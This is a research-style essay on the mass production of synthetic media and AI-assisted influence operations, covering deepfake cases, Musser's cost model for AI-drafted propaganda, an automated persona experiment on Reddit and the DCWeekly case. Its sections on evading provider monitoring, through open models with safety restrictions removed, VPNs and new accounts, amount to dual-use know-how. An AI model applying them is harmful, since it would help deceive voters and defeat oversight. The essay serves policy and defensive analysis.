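# Mass production of synthetic media and the targeting of whole societies

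## What are shallow fakes and synthetic media, and whom have they been aimed at?

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or altered. Musicians and film-makers use the same tools, and much of what is made has nothing to do with deception. The worry about the rest is that one operator can now produce fakes in bulk and aim them at a whole electorate instead of a single victim. Convincing fakes once took skilled labour, which limited their number. Software now does much of that work, automated accounts can publish the results, and advertising systems can show them to a chosen group. It is disputed whether more fakes have led to more people being deceived.

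### Shallow fakes, deepfakes and synthetic text

A shallow fake, or cheapfake, is misleading media made with ordinary editing or a false caption, without AI. In a well-known case from May 2019, somebody slowed C-SPAN's recording of a conference speech by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, until she seemed to slur. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted the clip. Two days after the speech, it had at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares, as Valverde reported in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (2019). Analysts put the speed at about 75 per cent of the original, according to The Independent's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*. They also thought that the editor had shifted the pitch, because slowed speech sounds unnaturally deep. People chose the speech, edited the recording and posted the result by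 hand.

An editor can also mislead by cutting a speech without changing its speed. Full Fact, in *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (2026), examined a clip in which Barack Obama seemed to call ordinary people too small-minded to govern their own affairs. Obama did speak the words, but he was describing a vision of power that he was contrasting with democracy. The crudest method is to put a false caption on an unaltered picture. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a primer for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, gives the example of a photograph of a Somali woman that circulated with a caption identifying her as the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar. The photograph was taken in 1978, four years before Omar was born.

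A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person, real or invented, saying or doing something that never happened. As Bateman (2020) explains in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) extracts mathematical patterns from samples of someone's face or voice, then generates new images or speech to match. By 2020, one vendor said five minutes of recorded speech was enough to copy a voice convincingly.

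The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructs one deepfake almost hour by hour. On the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, the New Orleans magician Paul Carpenter. Kramer had written it himself and included the word "malarkey" because Joe Biden is fond of it. Carpenter ran the script through a commercial voice generator from Eleven Labs and sent back two versions 76 minutes after the script arrived. He told his side of the story in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024).

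Kramer supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and made the calls appear to come from a number linked to a local organiser of the Biden write-in campaign. On Sunday evening the firm Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls, in which a voice like Biden's told Democrats to save their votes for November. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. AI was used only to speak the script in a familiar voice. People wrote the script, chose the recipients and disguised the caller's number, and ordinary robocall equipment did the dialling.

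Synthetic media do not have to depict anyone. In 2019 a Harvard student fed earlier public comments on government regulations into a text generator and had it write 1,001 new ones about a real proposed rule, at a total cost of less than $100. Bateman recounts that human reviewers could not tell them from real comments, and the agency's website accepted them all. Until the student withdrew them, they made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments the agency had received.

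Many fakes combine these elements. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported on a video business that reverses the roles in the robocall, with AI doing the writing and paid actors performing it in nearly identical clips that attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a one-minute reel of eight clips under a single false caption. One clip was real footage of a tower collapsing in Gaza in 2023, another showed an Israeli strike in Lebanon, five appeared to be fabricated, and Full Fact could not identify the last.

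Writers also define "deepfake" differently. Bateman calls it a slang term with no agreed technical definition and uses it only for video and audio, while some writers also apply it to text. The FCC borrowed a dictionary definition that covers any convincingly altered recording and does not mention AI, so the slowed Pelosi clip would arguably qualify. A definition limited to AI-made media is more useful for judging what AI has changed, since someone with editing software could have made the Pelosi clip long before voice cloning existed.

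### Four steps from a fake to its effect

Bateman wrote ten scenarios of financial deception and found that they share a sequence. Someone produces a fake and disseminates it, and someone else views it and responds, perhaps by believing it and acting on it. The sequence applies equally well to politics, where the four steps are making a fake, publishing it, reaching people with it, and changing what they think or do. The following sections take these steps in order and examine what automation has changed about each and what still limits attackers.

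A fake can spread widely without changing what people do, and the figures people quote often measure only how far it spread. For the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC counted 9,581 calls placed. Kramer told investigators that the calls had gone to 5,000 registered Democrats. According to NBC News, officials thought the calls had reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. None of these figures shows how many people listened to the whole call, let alone how many stayed home on primary day.

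View counts can mislead in the same way. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation of AI-fabricated clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appear to attack Democrats. The clips began to appear on X in September 2026, before the US midterm elections, and Russian operators used bots to inflate their view counts. Such an effort is an influence operation, an organised, usually covert attempt to change what a target audience thinks or does. This one used a social botnet, a set of automated accounts on social platforms under one operator's control. (In computer security, "botnet" usually means a network of hacked computers.) Social bots often pose as people with opinions, but the ones Bloomberg found were used to make the clips look more widely watched than they were.

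Targeting is choosing who sees a message, and tailoring is changing the message to suit them. Kramer did both by hand. He used the voter list to target the calls and a New Hampshire number to tailor them. He told investigators he chose that number because residents are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Every voter heard the same recording, so he tailored the calls only to New Hampshire voters as a group.

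### One victim or a whole public

Most early deepfakes had a single victim. Internet users coined the word in 2017 for videos that put the faces of female celebrities into pornography, and according to a 2019 count that Bateman cites, 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornographic. At first the makers needed many video samples of a face, which limited them to famous people. By 2020 they needed only one photograph, so anyone with a social media profile could become a victim. Harassers used such videos mainly against women. In April 2020 local authorities in India said that they had received reports of the videos being used for extortion.

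When criminals impersonate someone for money, the person whose likeness they copy is usually not the person they deceive. In 2019 criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and phoned a British subordinate, who recognised the accent and melody of the boss's speech and wired $243,000.

Bateman used cases like these to distinguish two types of synthetic media. "Narrowcast" synthetic media are tailored to a small, specific audience, such as one payroll officer, and sent through private channels such as a phone call. Four of the ten scenarios are narrowcast: identity theft, imposter scams, extortion with fake intimate images, and payment fraud. "Broadcast" synthetic media are made for mass consumption and spread through public channels such as social platforms. The other six scenarios are of this type and include a fake recording of a chief executive that moves a share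 price, a botnet that spreads rumours about a bank, and bulk comments on a proposed regulation.

Broadcast fakes pass through platforms and newsrooms, where moderators and fact-checkers have a chance to catch them. Fakes sent by phone, text message or email travel through relatively unmonitored channels, so defenders have to authenticate callers and filter spam instead. Bateman thought in 2020 that policymakers had focused on broadcast fakes and neglected the others.

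The distinction combines the size of the audience with the privacy of the channel, but a private channel can reach a large audience, as Kramer's robocall did when it went to thousands of voters. The number of people a fake depicts is a separate matter. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) concerns a video in which a man posing as Zyon Lewis claims to be a former student of James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate. The real Lewis said that he was not the man in the video. The fake misused one private citizen's identity to address an electorate.

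### What "societal-scale" can mean

People who warn of fakes on the scale of a society may mean any of three situations, each of which depends on different steps.

One fake may reach millions of people. Of the cases above, the Pelosi clip came closest to this, though its 2.4 million views don't mean that 2.4 million people saw it. A fake doesn't need AI to spread this way, but it has to be good enough, or welcome enough, for real people to pass it on.

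There may also be a very large number of different fakes, none of which has to be famous. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports on a McGill University study that found at least 293 social media accounts using deepfakes to spread divisive political content. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) describes a large network of political videos presented by invented specialists. Cheap production and automated publishing matter most here. Hundreds of accounts is still far from the millions of fakes in the more alarming warnings, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many Canadians or Germans watched.

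The remaining possibility is that many groups each see a different fake. In 2020, Bateman described a hypothetical scam that would clone the voices of all fifty US state governors, dial victims automatically, and choose the governor to match each victim's area code. No public channel would carry the whole campaign, so anyone outside it would see at most a fragment. Bateman doubted that the scam would make money, because many people would find a call from a governor odd.

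### What forecasters expected in 2019 and 2020

In 2019, experts quoted in Axios's *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* were less alarmed than the headlines about deepfakes. Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analyses disinformation, said that well-funded campaigns stole or repurposed divisive content because fabricating it was inefficient. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, expected deepfakes to be less of a problem than funny memes. Shallow fakes were cheaper and faster to make than deepfakes and needed no expertise. They could also evade forensic software that looks for traces of manipulation, since a genuine photograph with a false caption contains none.

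Hwang took deepfakes more seriously but expected the danger to come from a few skilled actors. Hwang argued that detectors learn from examples, and a popular face-swapping app fills the web with examples, so the fakes that anyone can make are also the easiest to catch. Detectors do badly on fakes from models whose output was missing from their training data. A state or a well-funded campaign could therefore build its own model, train it on unusual recordings, and hold the fake back until nobody had time to debunk it. In a second paper, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang repeated the forecast and wrote that such actors are limited by the need to avoid attribution, the time it takes to train a model, and the availability of data.

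The New Hampshire robocall fits Hwang's argument poorly. Its maker, a magician with an account on a commercial website, told NBC News that the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Hwang was right that common tools leave recognisable traces, since outside experts identified Eleven Labs' software as the source and the company reportedly banned the account on 26 January. But the calls had gone out five days earlier. Hwang's argument depends on a checkpoint between fakes made with common tools and the public, and a phone call passes through none. This single case cannot rule out expertly hidden fakes, which would be the hardest kind to count because they are designed to go undetected.

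The 2019 view is now only partly right. Shallow fakes are still in use, as Bateman also expected, and an editor could have made the Obama splice of October 2026 twenty years earlier. François's claim about serious propagandists no longer holds for operators who fabricate clips of Robert De Niro giving speeches he never gave. The claim was about efficiency, and fabricated clips have since become much cheaper to make.

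The primer's other main argument has held up better than its forecast. The primer warned that attention to deepfakes could distract from other uses of machine learning that might matter as much or more, such as swarms of false identities that can converse believably with real users, and models of social behaviour that help a campaign choose its targets.

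## How did human labour limit fakes, and how far has automation removed the limit?

Forecasters in 2019 doubted that deepfakes would be widely used, largely because stolen and recaptioned material was cheaper. Whether it is still cheaper depends on a few wages and prices. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) combines these costs for short social media posts. It compares three ways of working: a person writes every post, a person reviews drafts from a language model (a program that generates text), or the model runs unsupervised. Most of the paper's prices are now out of date, but its formulas still work with new ones.

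### What a hand-written post cost

If a writer earns w per hour and writes L posts in that hour, one more post costs w/L. This marginal cost excludes what the operator has already spent on an office, managers and accounts.

Musser took the figures for pay and output from journalists' reports on Russian operations. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company known as a troll factory, advertised jobs at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 an apparently related group, Cyber Front Z, offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour to a reporter who had applied for a job to investigate it. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency asked the staff who ran its Twitter accounts for only five or six tweets an hour.

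On those figures, a post costs between $0.06, if workers earn $1.41 an hour and write 25 posts in that time, and $1.91, if they earn $9.53 and write five. Musser sampled at random from both ranges and got an average of $0.44. That is close to the 50 cents that Chinese government commenters supposedly earned per post, though Musser notes that later research questioned this claim.

At 44 cents each, ten million posts cost $4.4 million in wages. Staffing such a campaign may be harder than funding it. At 15 posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range, ten million posts take about 667,000 hours, a year's work for some 350 full-time staff. The operator has to recruit them, manage them and keep them quiet, and they have to write in the target country's language. Many did this badly, and Musser points out that stilted phrasing, literally translated idioms and text pasted across many accounts have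 often exposed foreign campaigns.

### Replacing the writer with a reviewer

Musser thought that few operators in 2023 would let a model post unsupervised, so the main case in the paper is a team. The model drafts, and a person approves, lightly edits or discards each draft. The calculation needs three more quantities:

- a, the speed-up: how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post;
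- IC, the inference cost: the price of the computing that generates one draft;
- p, the usable share: the proportion of drafts good enough to post.

Each draft costs w/(aL) in the reviewer's time plus IC in computing. Since only a share p of the drafts survive, the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post:

cost per post = (w/(aL) + IC) / p

Writing a post by hand costs $0.44 on average (w/L). If reviewing is five times faster than writing and generating a draft costs one cent, each draft costs $0.088 in reviewer time and $0.098 in total. The cost of a post then depends on how many drafts are usable.

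| Usable share (p) | Cost per post | Compared with $0.44 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.49 | 11% dearer |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% cheaper |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% cheaper |
| 80% | $0.12 | 72% cheaper |

In this example the two methods cost the same when about 22 per cent of drafts are usable. Musser varied a from 2 to 10, along with the other inputs, and estimated an average break-even point of about 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51. A model that gave usable text three times in four would cut the cost of a post by about two thirds and save roughly $3 million over ten million posts, though the interval for that saving runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model would cut the cost by up to 70 per cent.

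Language models had probably passed the 25 per cent threshold before Musser wrote the paper. In an experiment it cites, researchers had GPT-3, a model OpenAI announced in 2020, write 18 articles making the same claims as existing propaganda. Only two failed to make the intended point. Musser admits that this is a low standard for "usable", but an operator's standard may also be low.

The least certain input is a, because Musser had no figures on propagandists and took the range from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. The break-even point depends far more on a than on wages or computing. There is also a trade-off between a and p, because a reviewer who spends longer rescuing weak drafts raises the usable share but works more slowly.

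Because computing is so cheap, the condition for saving money is roughly a > 1/p, meaning that reviewing has to be faster than writing by more than the number of drafts it takes to get a usable one. Wages cancel out of this condition. Kaufman (2020), in *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, quoted Hwang as saying that the Internet Research Agency and others accomplished a lot with cheap labour and probably had little to gain from even small AI projects. Cheap labour does reduce the dollars saved, but it doesn't make writing by hand the cheaper method, because the reviewer is just as cheap as the writer. Hwang's point holds only at the lowest wages, where a cent of computing is no longer small next to the cost of labour. For a post that costs $0.06 by hand, the model in the example breaks even only if at least 37 per cent of its drafts are usable.

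Labour makes up most of the cost as long as somebody reads every draft. In the example, a draft costs $0.098, of which $0.088 is the reviewer's time, so a model that cost nothing to run would save only a cent. With a reviewer, even a flawless model makes posts only four or five times cheaper than writing them by hand. Dismissing the reviewer leaves only the cent of computing, which makes posts about ten times cheaper again.

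Without human review, the operator has no quality control, and how much that matters depends on the aim. Musser notes that an operator who only wants to distract people, and doesn't care how good any one post is, can run a campaign without review. So p, the share of outputs the operator considers usable, partly measures the operator's standards, and it is 1 for an operator who will post anything.

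### What generation costs now

As of August 2026, Google charged developers the standard rates below, and about half as much for most text, speech and image work submitted in bulk. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post.

| Medium | Price | One item |
|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.30 to $12 per million tokens | 40-token post: $0.0005 at most |
| Speech | $0.015 to $0.03 a minute | 30-second message: about a cent |
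| Image | $0.02 to $0.24 each | $0.02 to $0.24 |
| Video with sound | $0.05 to $0.60 a second | 20-second clip: $1 to $12 |

In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, its best model, or about a quarter of a cent for a post. According to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for developers, Google's newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, costs $20 per million from 1 December 2026, or less than a tenth of a cent for a post. Google also bills for the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so a post from a flagship may cost several times as much.

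Suppose cheaper computing cuts the cost of generating a draft from a cent to a tenth of a cent. With 80 per cent of drafts usable, a reviewed post in the worked example would cost $0.11 instead of $0.12. The saving would matter more to operations that pay their writers least. Where a post costs $0.06 to write by hand, the share of drafts that must be usable for the model to break even would fall from 37 per cent to 22, so the model would cost less than even the cheapest writers Musser found.

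Better models have presumably also raised p, since they produce fewer unusable outputs, and perhaps a, since they need less prompting. These gains would save more than lower prices do, but there are few measurements of either for propaganda work.

Speech is almost as cheap as text. The audio for the Biden robocall cost Carpenter $1 in 2024, and at Google's rates half a minute of synthetic speech costs about a cent. (Google's price is for generated speech in general, and a copy of a particular person's voice may cost more.)

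There is also an estimate of what a political operator pays for video. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that each post from a crowd of AI-generated Trump supporters on TikTok probably cost $1 to $3. The figure comes from Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of Doublespeed, a start-up that runs synthetic influencers for advertisers. Nobody has established who made the videos, so Lakhani was estimating from outside, and he has an interest in making AI influencers sound cheap because he sells them. Doublespeed also advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person team that used to cost $40,000, for a tenth of the money. The $1 to $3 estimate is consistent with Google's list prices. At $0.10 a second, a common rate there for ordinary resolution, it buys 10 to 30 seconds of video, about the length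 of a short clip.

Musser's formula gives a different result for video. If a reviewer on $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's wage range, spends five minutes prompting for a clip and checking it, the labour costs 46 cents and the generation costs $2. Computing is then four fifths of the cost, even with a person watching every clip. Each rejected clip wastes $2.46, and if half are usable, the operator pays $4.92 for each one posted. A video operator therefore has more reason to accept a flawed clip than a text reviewer has to accept a flawed draft, since the text reviewer can get another in seconds.

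*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that generative AI now makes convincing text, images, audio and video at negligible marginal cost, and that this "cost collapse" widens the pool of capable adversaries and lets them try again until a fake looks right. The paper doesn't measure the costs, but the prices above support the claim for text and speech, and nearly do for images. Video is cheap, but its cost is not negligible. At Lakhani's estimate, ten thousand clips cost $10,000 to $30,000, a minor expense for a political party or a government but a noticeable one for a lone hobbyist.

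### The objection that AI fakes cost too much to scale

Before people could rent such tools by the second, cost was a common reason to doubt that AI fakes would spread. An essay in The New Atlantis, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argued that a presidential election, a pandemic and a war had produced so few prominent deepfakes because making them wasn't worth the trouble. A propagandist would need skilled engineers, thousands of dollars' worth of processors, weeks to train the model, and someone to write the speeches.

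The best deepfakes did take substantial time and money. The maker of the Tom Cruise deepfakes that spread on TikTok in 2021 trained a model for two months on two graphics cards that cost more than $5,795 each. Passable fakes were already much cheaper. In August 2020 Kaufman described a convincing deepfake of Tom Hanks that Philip Tully, a data scientist at the security company FireEye, had built for less than $100 with open-source code. The objection was therefore already overstated when it appeared, at least for people who could follow published code.

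That argument has since lost nearly all its force as a claim about production. The provider owns the processors and has already paid the engineers and finished the training, and a language model will draft the speech for a fraction of a cent. In the second of the 2020 papers, written for CSET (the Georgetown centre where Musser also worked), Hwang correctly expected crude deepfakes to become easier to misuse as the tools became commodities.

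The New Atlantis essay also argued from Russia's actions. Days before the invasion, Russia apparently drove a car containing corpses over a bomb and blamed Ukraine, and investigators needed a week to disprove the story. A few weeks later, fact-checkers debunked a crude deepfake of President Zelensky within minutes. This argument doesn't depend on the price of video, because even a fake that costs a cent is a waste if nobody believes it. Recaptioning an old photograph is also nearly free, so cheap generation has only removed a cost disadvantage of synthetic media. If synthetic media now has an advantage over shallow fakes, it lies in volume and variety, because recaptioning requires somebody to find a suitable existing photograph.

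### The work that people still do

Musser's formula covers writing and reviewing, but people must also decide what a campaign will claim, about whom and when, and set up its accounts. Musser concedes that setting up the accounts often costs more than the content.

OpenAI bans covert influence operations from its services and publishes accounts of the ones it catches. The people in these accounts resemble office workers. OpenAI (2026) described a group, probably in China, who were likely part of the social media team at a private technology company. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese that would pass as the opinions of Americans from various backgrounds. *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another group that used the model to write short comments and draw political cartoons about US trade policy. They also used it to edit their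 work reports, which suggests that they had a supervisor, and to help design a system for monitoring social media.

In these cases, models have taken over translation, drafting, drawing and even some of the prompt writing. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) reports that a Russian operator had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's video generator. People still chose the story. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign built on a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be based in Israel and published a made-up index of national "sovereignty" that helped to push pro-Russian narratives. ChatGPT could write the posts, but a person presumably thought of the institute. A model could also propose such schemes, and OpenAI's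 cases don't rule out that some operators ask for ideas.

Choosing a story takes an operator the same effort whether they then make one version or a thousand. Automation has therefore made variants of a story very easy to produce, but the number of separate stories still depends on people's time and imagination.

Operators seem more willing to skip checking the output than any other job. Musser cites accounts on Twitter in 2023 that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, evidently because nobody had read it first. The TikTok avatars had similar lapses. Women in different videos spoke the same line under the same ungrammatical caption, and other captions called Trump their favourite "presidont". According to The Star, one avatar spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day. Correcting a caption takes seconds, so either nobody was checking or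 the checker's English was no better than the writer's. Researchers who read the comments thought that many viewers took the avatars for real people anyway, so skipping the review may have done the operation little harm.

### Can a machine do the checking?

An operator who wants quality at low cost would give the reviewer's job to a second model. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested something close to this on ordinary hardware with four small models. The largest had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which a powerful home computer can run. Another, Gemini Nano, comes with Google's Chrome browser.

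Each of the four models played eight personas. A persona is the invented identity that a fake account keeps up, and here it consisted mainly of a political position from far left to far right, a style, a tone, and an instruction such as to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The models replied to 180 discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each discussion, each model wrote two replies as each persona, one to the original post and one arguing with the comment that the original poster had found most persuasive. This produced 11,520 replies.

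One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, then graded every reply. It scored style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and Olejnik calls the average of the three "persona fidelity". The typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3. The grader found no refusals, although half of the personas were political extremists. Among the far-left and far-right personas, it marked 42 to 64 per cent of direct replies as extreme, depending on the model, and 69 to 85 per cent of replies to a counter-argument.

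The choice of model made little difference to the replies, accounting for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in either persona fidelity or ideological consistency. The persona mattered more. Once the grader saw the discussion as well as the reply, warm and motivational personas gained up to 0.5 points, while sarcastic and condescending ones lost up to 0.6. Olejnik calls this "persona-over-model". An operator can therefore treat models of this size as more or less interchangeable. The skilled work is writing the character description, which a person does once and can reuse for every post.

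The finding is weaker than the phrase suggests. Olejnik compared the models on only eight averages each, one per persona, which is too few to detect a modest difference, and all four models were of broadly similar ability. The models also differed widely in how well they followed instructions. They were supposed to write about 300 characters, but only 3 to 25 per cent of their direct replies came within a fifth of that length.

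The lack of human raters is a bigger problem. Qwen graded its own replies along with the others', but it gave itself the lowest fidelity scores of the four, so favouritism doesn't seem to be the main worry. Repeating the grading with the randomness turned off barely changed the scores, so the grader was consistent. That doesn't show it was accurate, because nobody asked people whether the far-right replies sounded like a far-right person or like a machine's idea of one. Olejnik also didn't measure persuasion, posted nothing on a live platform, and tested only short English replies from a single forum.

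In Musser's formula, this design replaces the reviewer's wage with the cost of more computing. Olejnik's grader made ten judgements on each reply. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost one cent, compared with 8.8 cents for the human reviewer in the worked example. An operator who already owns the hardware would pay only for electricity. But the grader checked only voice and politics, whereas a careful human reviewer would also catch an implausible claim or an account that had given a different home town the week before.

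Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are technically feasible today. The experiment supports this for writing and grading replies, but a working operation would also need memory, rules for when to post and what to answer, and software to run the accounts. Olejnik didn't build these parts, but describes the obstacle as effort rather than missing capability. In Olejnik's timetable, people still approve the content at the present stage, semi-autonomous agents come next, and systems that improve their own campaigns follow some years later.

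### Why monitoring by AI companies adds so little cost

A propagandist who uses ChatGPT or Gemini is working on somebody else's computers. The company can look for suspicious requests and ban the account. Musser put this into the formula with two more quantities, λ, the chance that the company detects misuse on any one draft, and P, what a ban costs the operator. The expected cost of a post becomes

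(w/(aL) + IC + Pλ) / p

Musser assumed that getting round a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, mostly to set up a new account, at an average cost of $6.84. In the worked example, where 80 per cent of drafts are usable, the cost of a post rises from $0.12 to $0.13 if the company catches one draft in a thousand, and to $0.21 if it catches one in a hundred. At four in a hundred the cost reaches $0.46, and the operator would do better to go back to human writers. Musser also estimates that a detection rate of about 4 per cent would drive a propagandist back to hand-writing, with an interval from 0.9 to 12 per cent. That is a demanding standard, since the company would have to catch each new account after about 25 drafts.

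All this assumes that writing by hand is the only alternative. An operator can also use an open model, which anyone can download and run privately without a company seeing the prompts. If an open model gives usable drafts 70 per cent of the time, against 80 for the monitored one, a post from the open model costs $0.14, and the operator will switch to it once monitoring pushes the cost of the better model above that. Monitoring can therefore add less than two cents a post, or $175,000 over ten million posts, a limit reached when the company catches about one draft in 500. Musser reports an added cost of under $250,000 for an open model that performs 90 per cent as well as the monitored one, compared with roughly $1 million to $3.5 million when no open model exists. (The paper also gives $740,000 for a smaller gap, 70 per cent against 75, but its own formula yields only about $95,000 there.)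 If the open model is equally good, monitoring adds nothing, because the operator loses nothing by switching.

Setting up an open model costs little. Musser assumed that adapting one to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would cost $600, and found that this pays off beyond about 130,000 posts if the provider of a commercial model catches one draft in a thousand. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only beyond some 410 million posts, so even a state has little reason to train its own when it can use one that others have released. In a summary for CSET, Musser judged that a detection rate of about 1 per cent might be enough to move propagandists from commercial models to open ones.

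Some operators have moved to self-hosted models. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, the Russian influence network CopyCop generates content with versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models that it runs itself. Recorded Future identified two models that the network probably uses, both with their safety restrictions removed. Both are built on a version with only eight billion parameters, which is smaller than at least three of the four models in Olejnik's test. Training a model to refuse, which lowers p in Musser's terms, fails in the same way. An operator can download a model that somebody has already modified not to refuse, and the unmodified models in Olejnik's test didn't refuse in the first place.

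Yet plenty of operators still use ChatGPT, where they can expect a ban. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but the Chinese groups it banned had connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Musser wrote in 2023 that propagandists may choose the easiest method over the cheapest, much as they took up AI images only when the tools became simple, years after the technology existed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models for different parts of the job, so a ban at one company interrupts only some of the work.

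Musser's P also covers only the hours a worker spends getting round a ban, not the risk of exposure. A covert operator who works through a provider's servers risks revealing the aims and targets of the whole campaign, and Olejnik gives this as a reason for such operators to avoid those servers. In an example from the same OpenAI report, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI connected to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which the security services had apparently launched without OpenAI's model. The user also described dozens of other tactics, from forged documents to false complaints against dissidents' accounts, in an effort that involved at least hundreds of staff and locally run AI models. Monitoring didn't stop the campaign or make it noticeably more expensive, but it did reveal the campaign to outsiders.

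## Did propagandists who adopted AI produce more?

Musser's cost model implies that an operator who switches to AI can publish more for the same money. Testing this requires a full record of what one operation published before and after the switch, and covert operations rarely leave one. The Russian-linked website DCWeekly left one because its operators ran it on WordPress, publishing software that lets outsiders download a site's archive.

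### DCWeekly before and after September 2023

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. People who passed on its made-up stories could cite what looked like a news report. The best-known was that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated it to explain his opposition to further support for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

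DCWeekly helped spread over a dozen such fabrications. The operators took most of its other articles from other outlets so that the site would look like a working newsroom.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded the archive before the BBC's report and, in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of 94 a day. Until 20 September, every story was copied almost exactly from a handful of sites, mainly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators changed little except the name of the source. From then on the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures usually still matched a story published elsewhere the same day. One article from 20 September ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

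The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day once its operators used AI. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. Stray notes in the text show that the operators also used the model to help choose stories by scoring candidates for importance. A Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax authority received a score of 75.

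The operators could also use a wider range of sources. When they copied articles, they needed ones that already had the right slant. After adopting AI, they could take a mainstream report, or one in another language from Russian state media, and have the model translate it and add the slant. One article still contained a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats and Biden in a negative light.

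Wack and colleagues also tried to measure the range of topics. They used a program that groups words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share p of each article belongs to each topic. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55 per cent, though Wack and colleagues call it almost double. This measures the mix of topics within each article, not the variety across the site, so a site that published single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score zero.

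A separate test compared articles from June and October 2023, using a model that rated how well a topic label fitted each article, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have affected the scores, but those for guns and crime still rose after Wack and colleagues allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The subject matter changed, but they could not tell whether the operators intended the change.

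The researchers ran a survey experiment to test whether quality had suffered. They randomly picked ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and agreed on the main claim of each. They then recruited a sample of American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and kept 880 after dropping 12 who rushed or failed an attention check. Participants read material from only one period and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the article's claim and how credible they found the website.

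Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by about 1% of the scale.

### Why a 2.4-fold rise is hard to interpret

Wack and colleagues studied a single site, DCWeekly, and had no similar site without AI to compare it with. They say they cannot rule out other changes in the month of the switch, such as new staff or more money. Nobody knows why the site's output slowed just before the switch. The researchers also ran a regression discontinuity, which estimates the jump at the moment of the switch from the trends on either side of it. That estimate is probably too large because of the slowdown, so the comparison with the busier months is safer.

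A bigger difficulty is that Musser's model compares AI with people who write, and these operators had been copying articles. Copying takes hardly any labour, and a simple script could have copied 2.4 times as many articles, so the rise doesn't measure how much writing time AI saves. Perhaps AI saved them time on choosing stories, or perhaps they thought more copies would be useless because anyone could trace them with a search. AI certainly let them use sources they couldn't have used before and produce text that had the slant they wanted and that no search would match.

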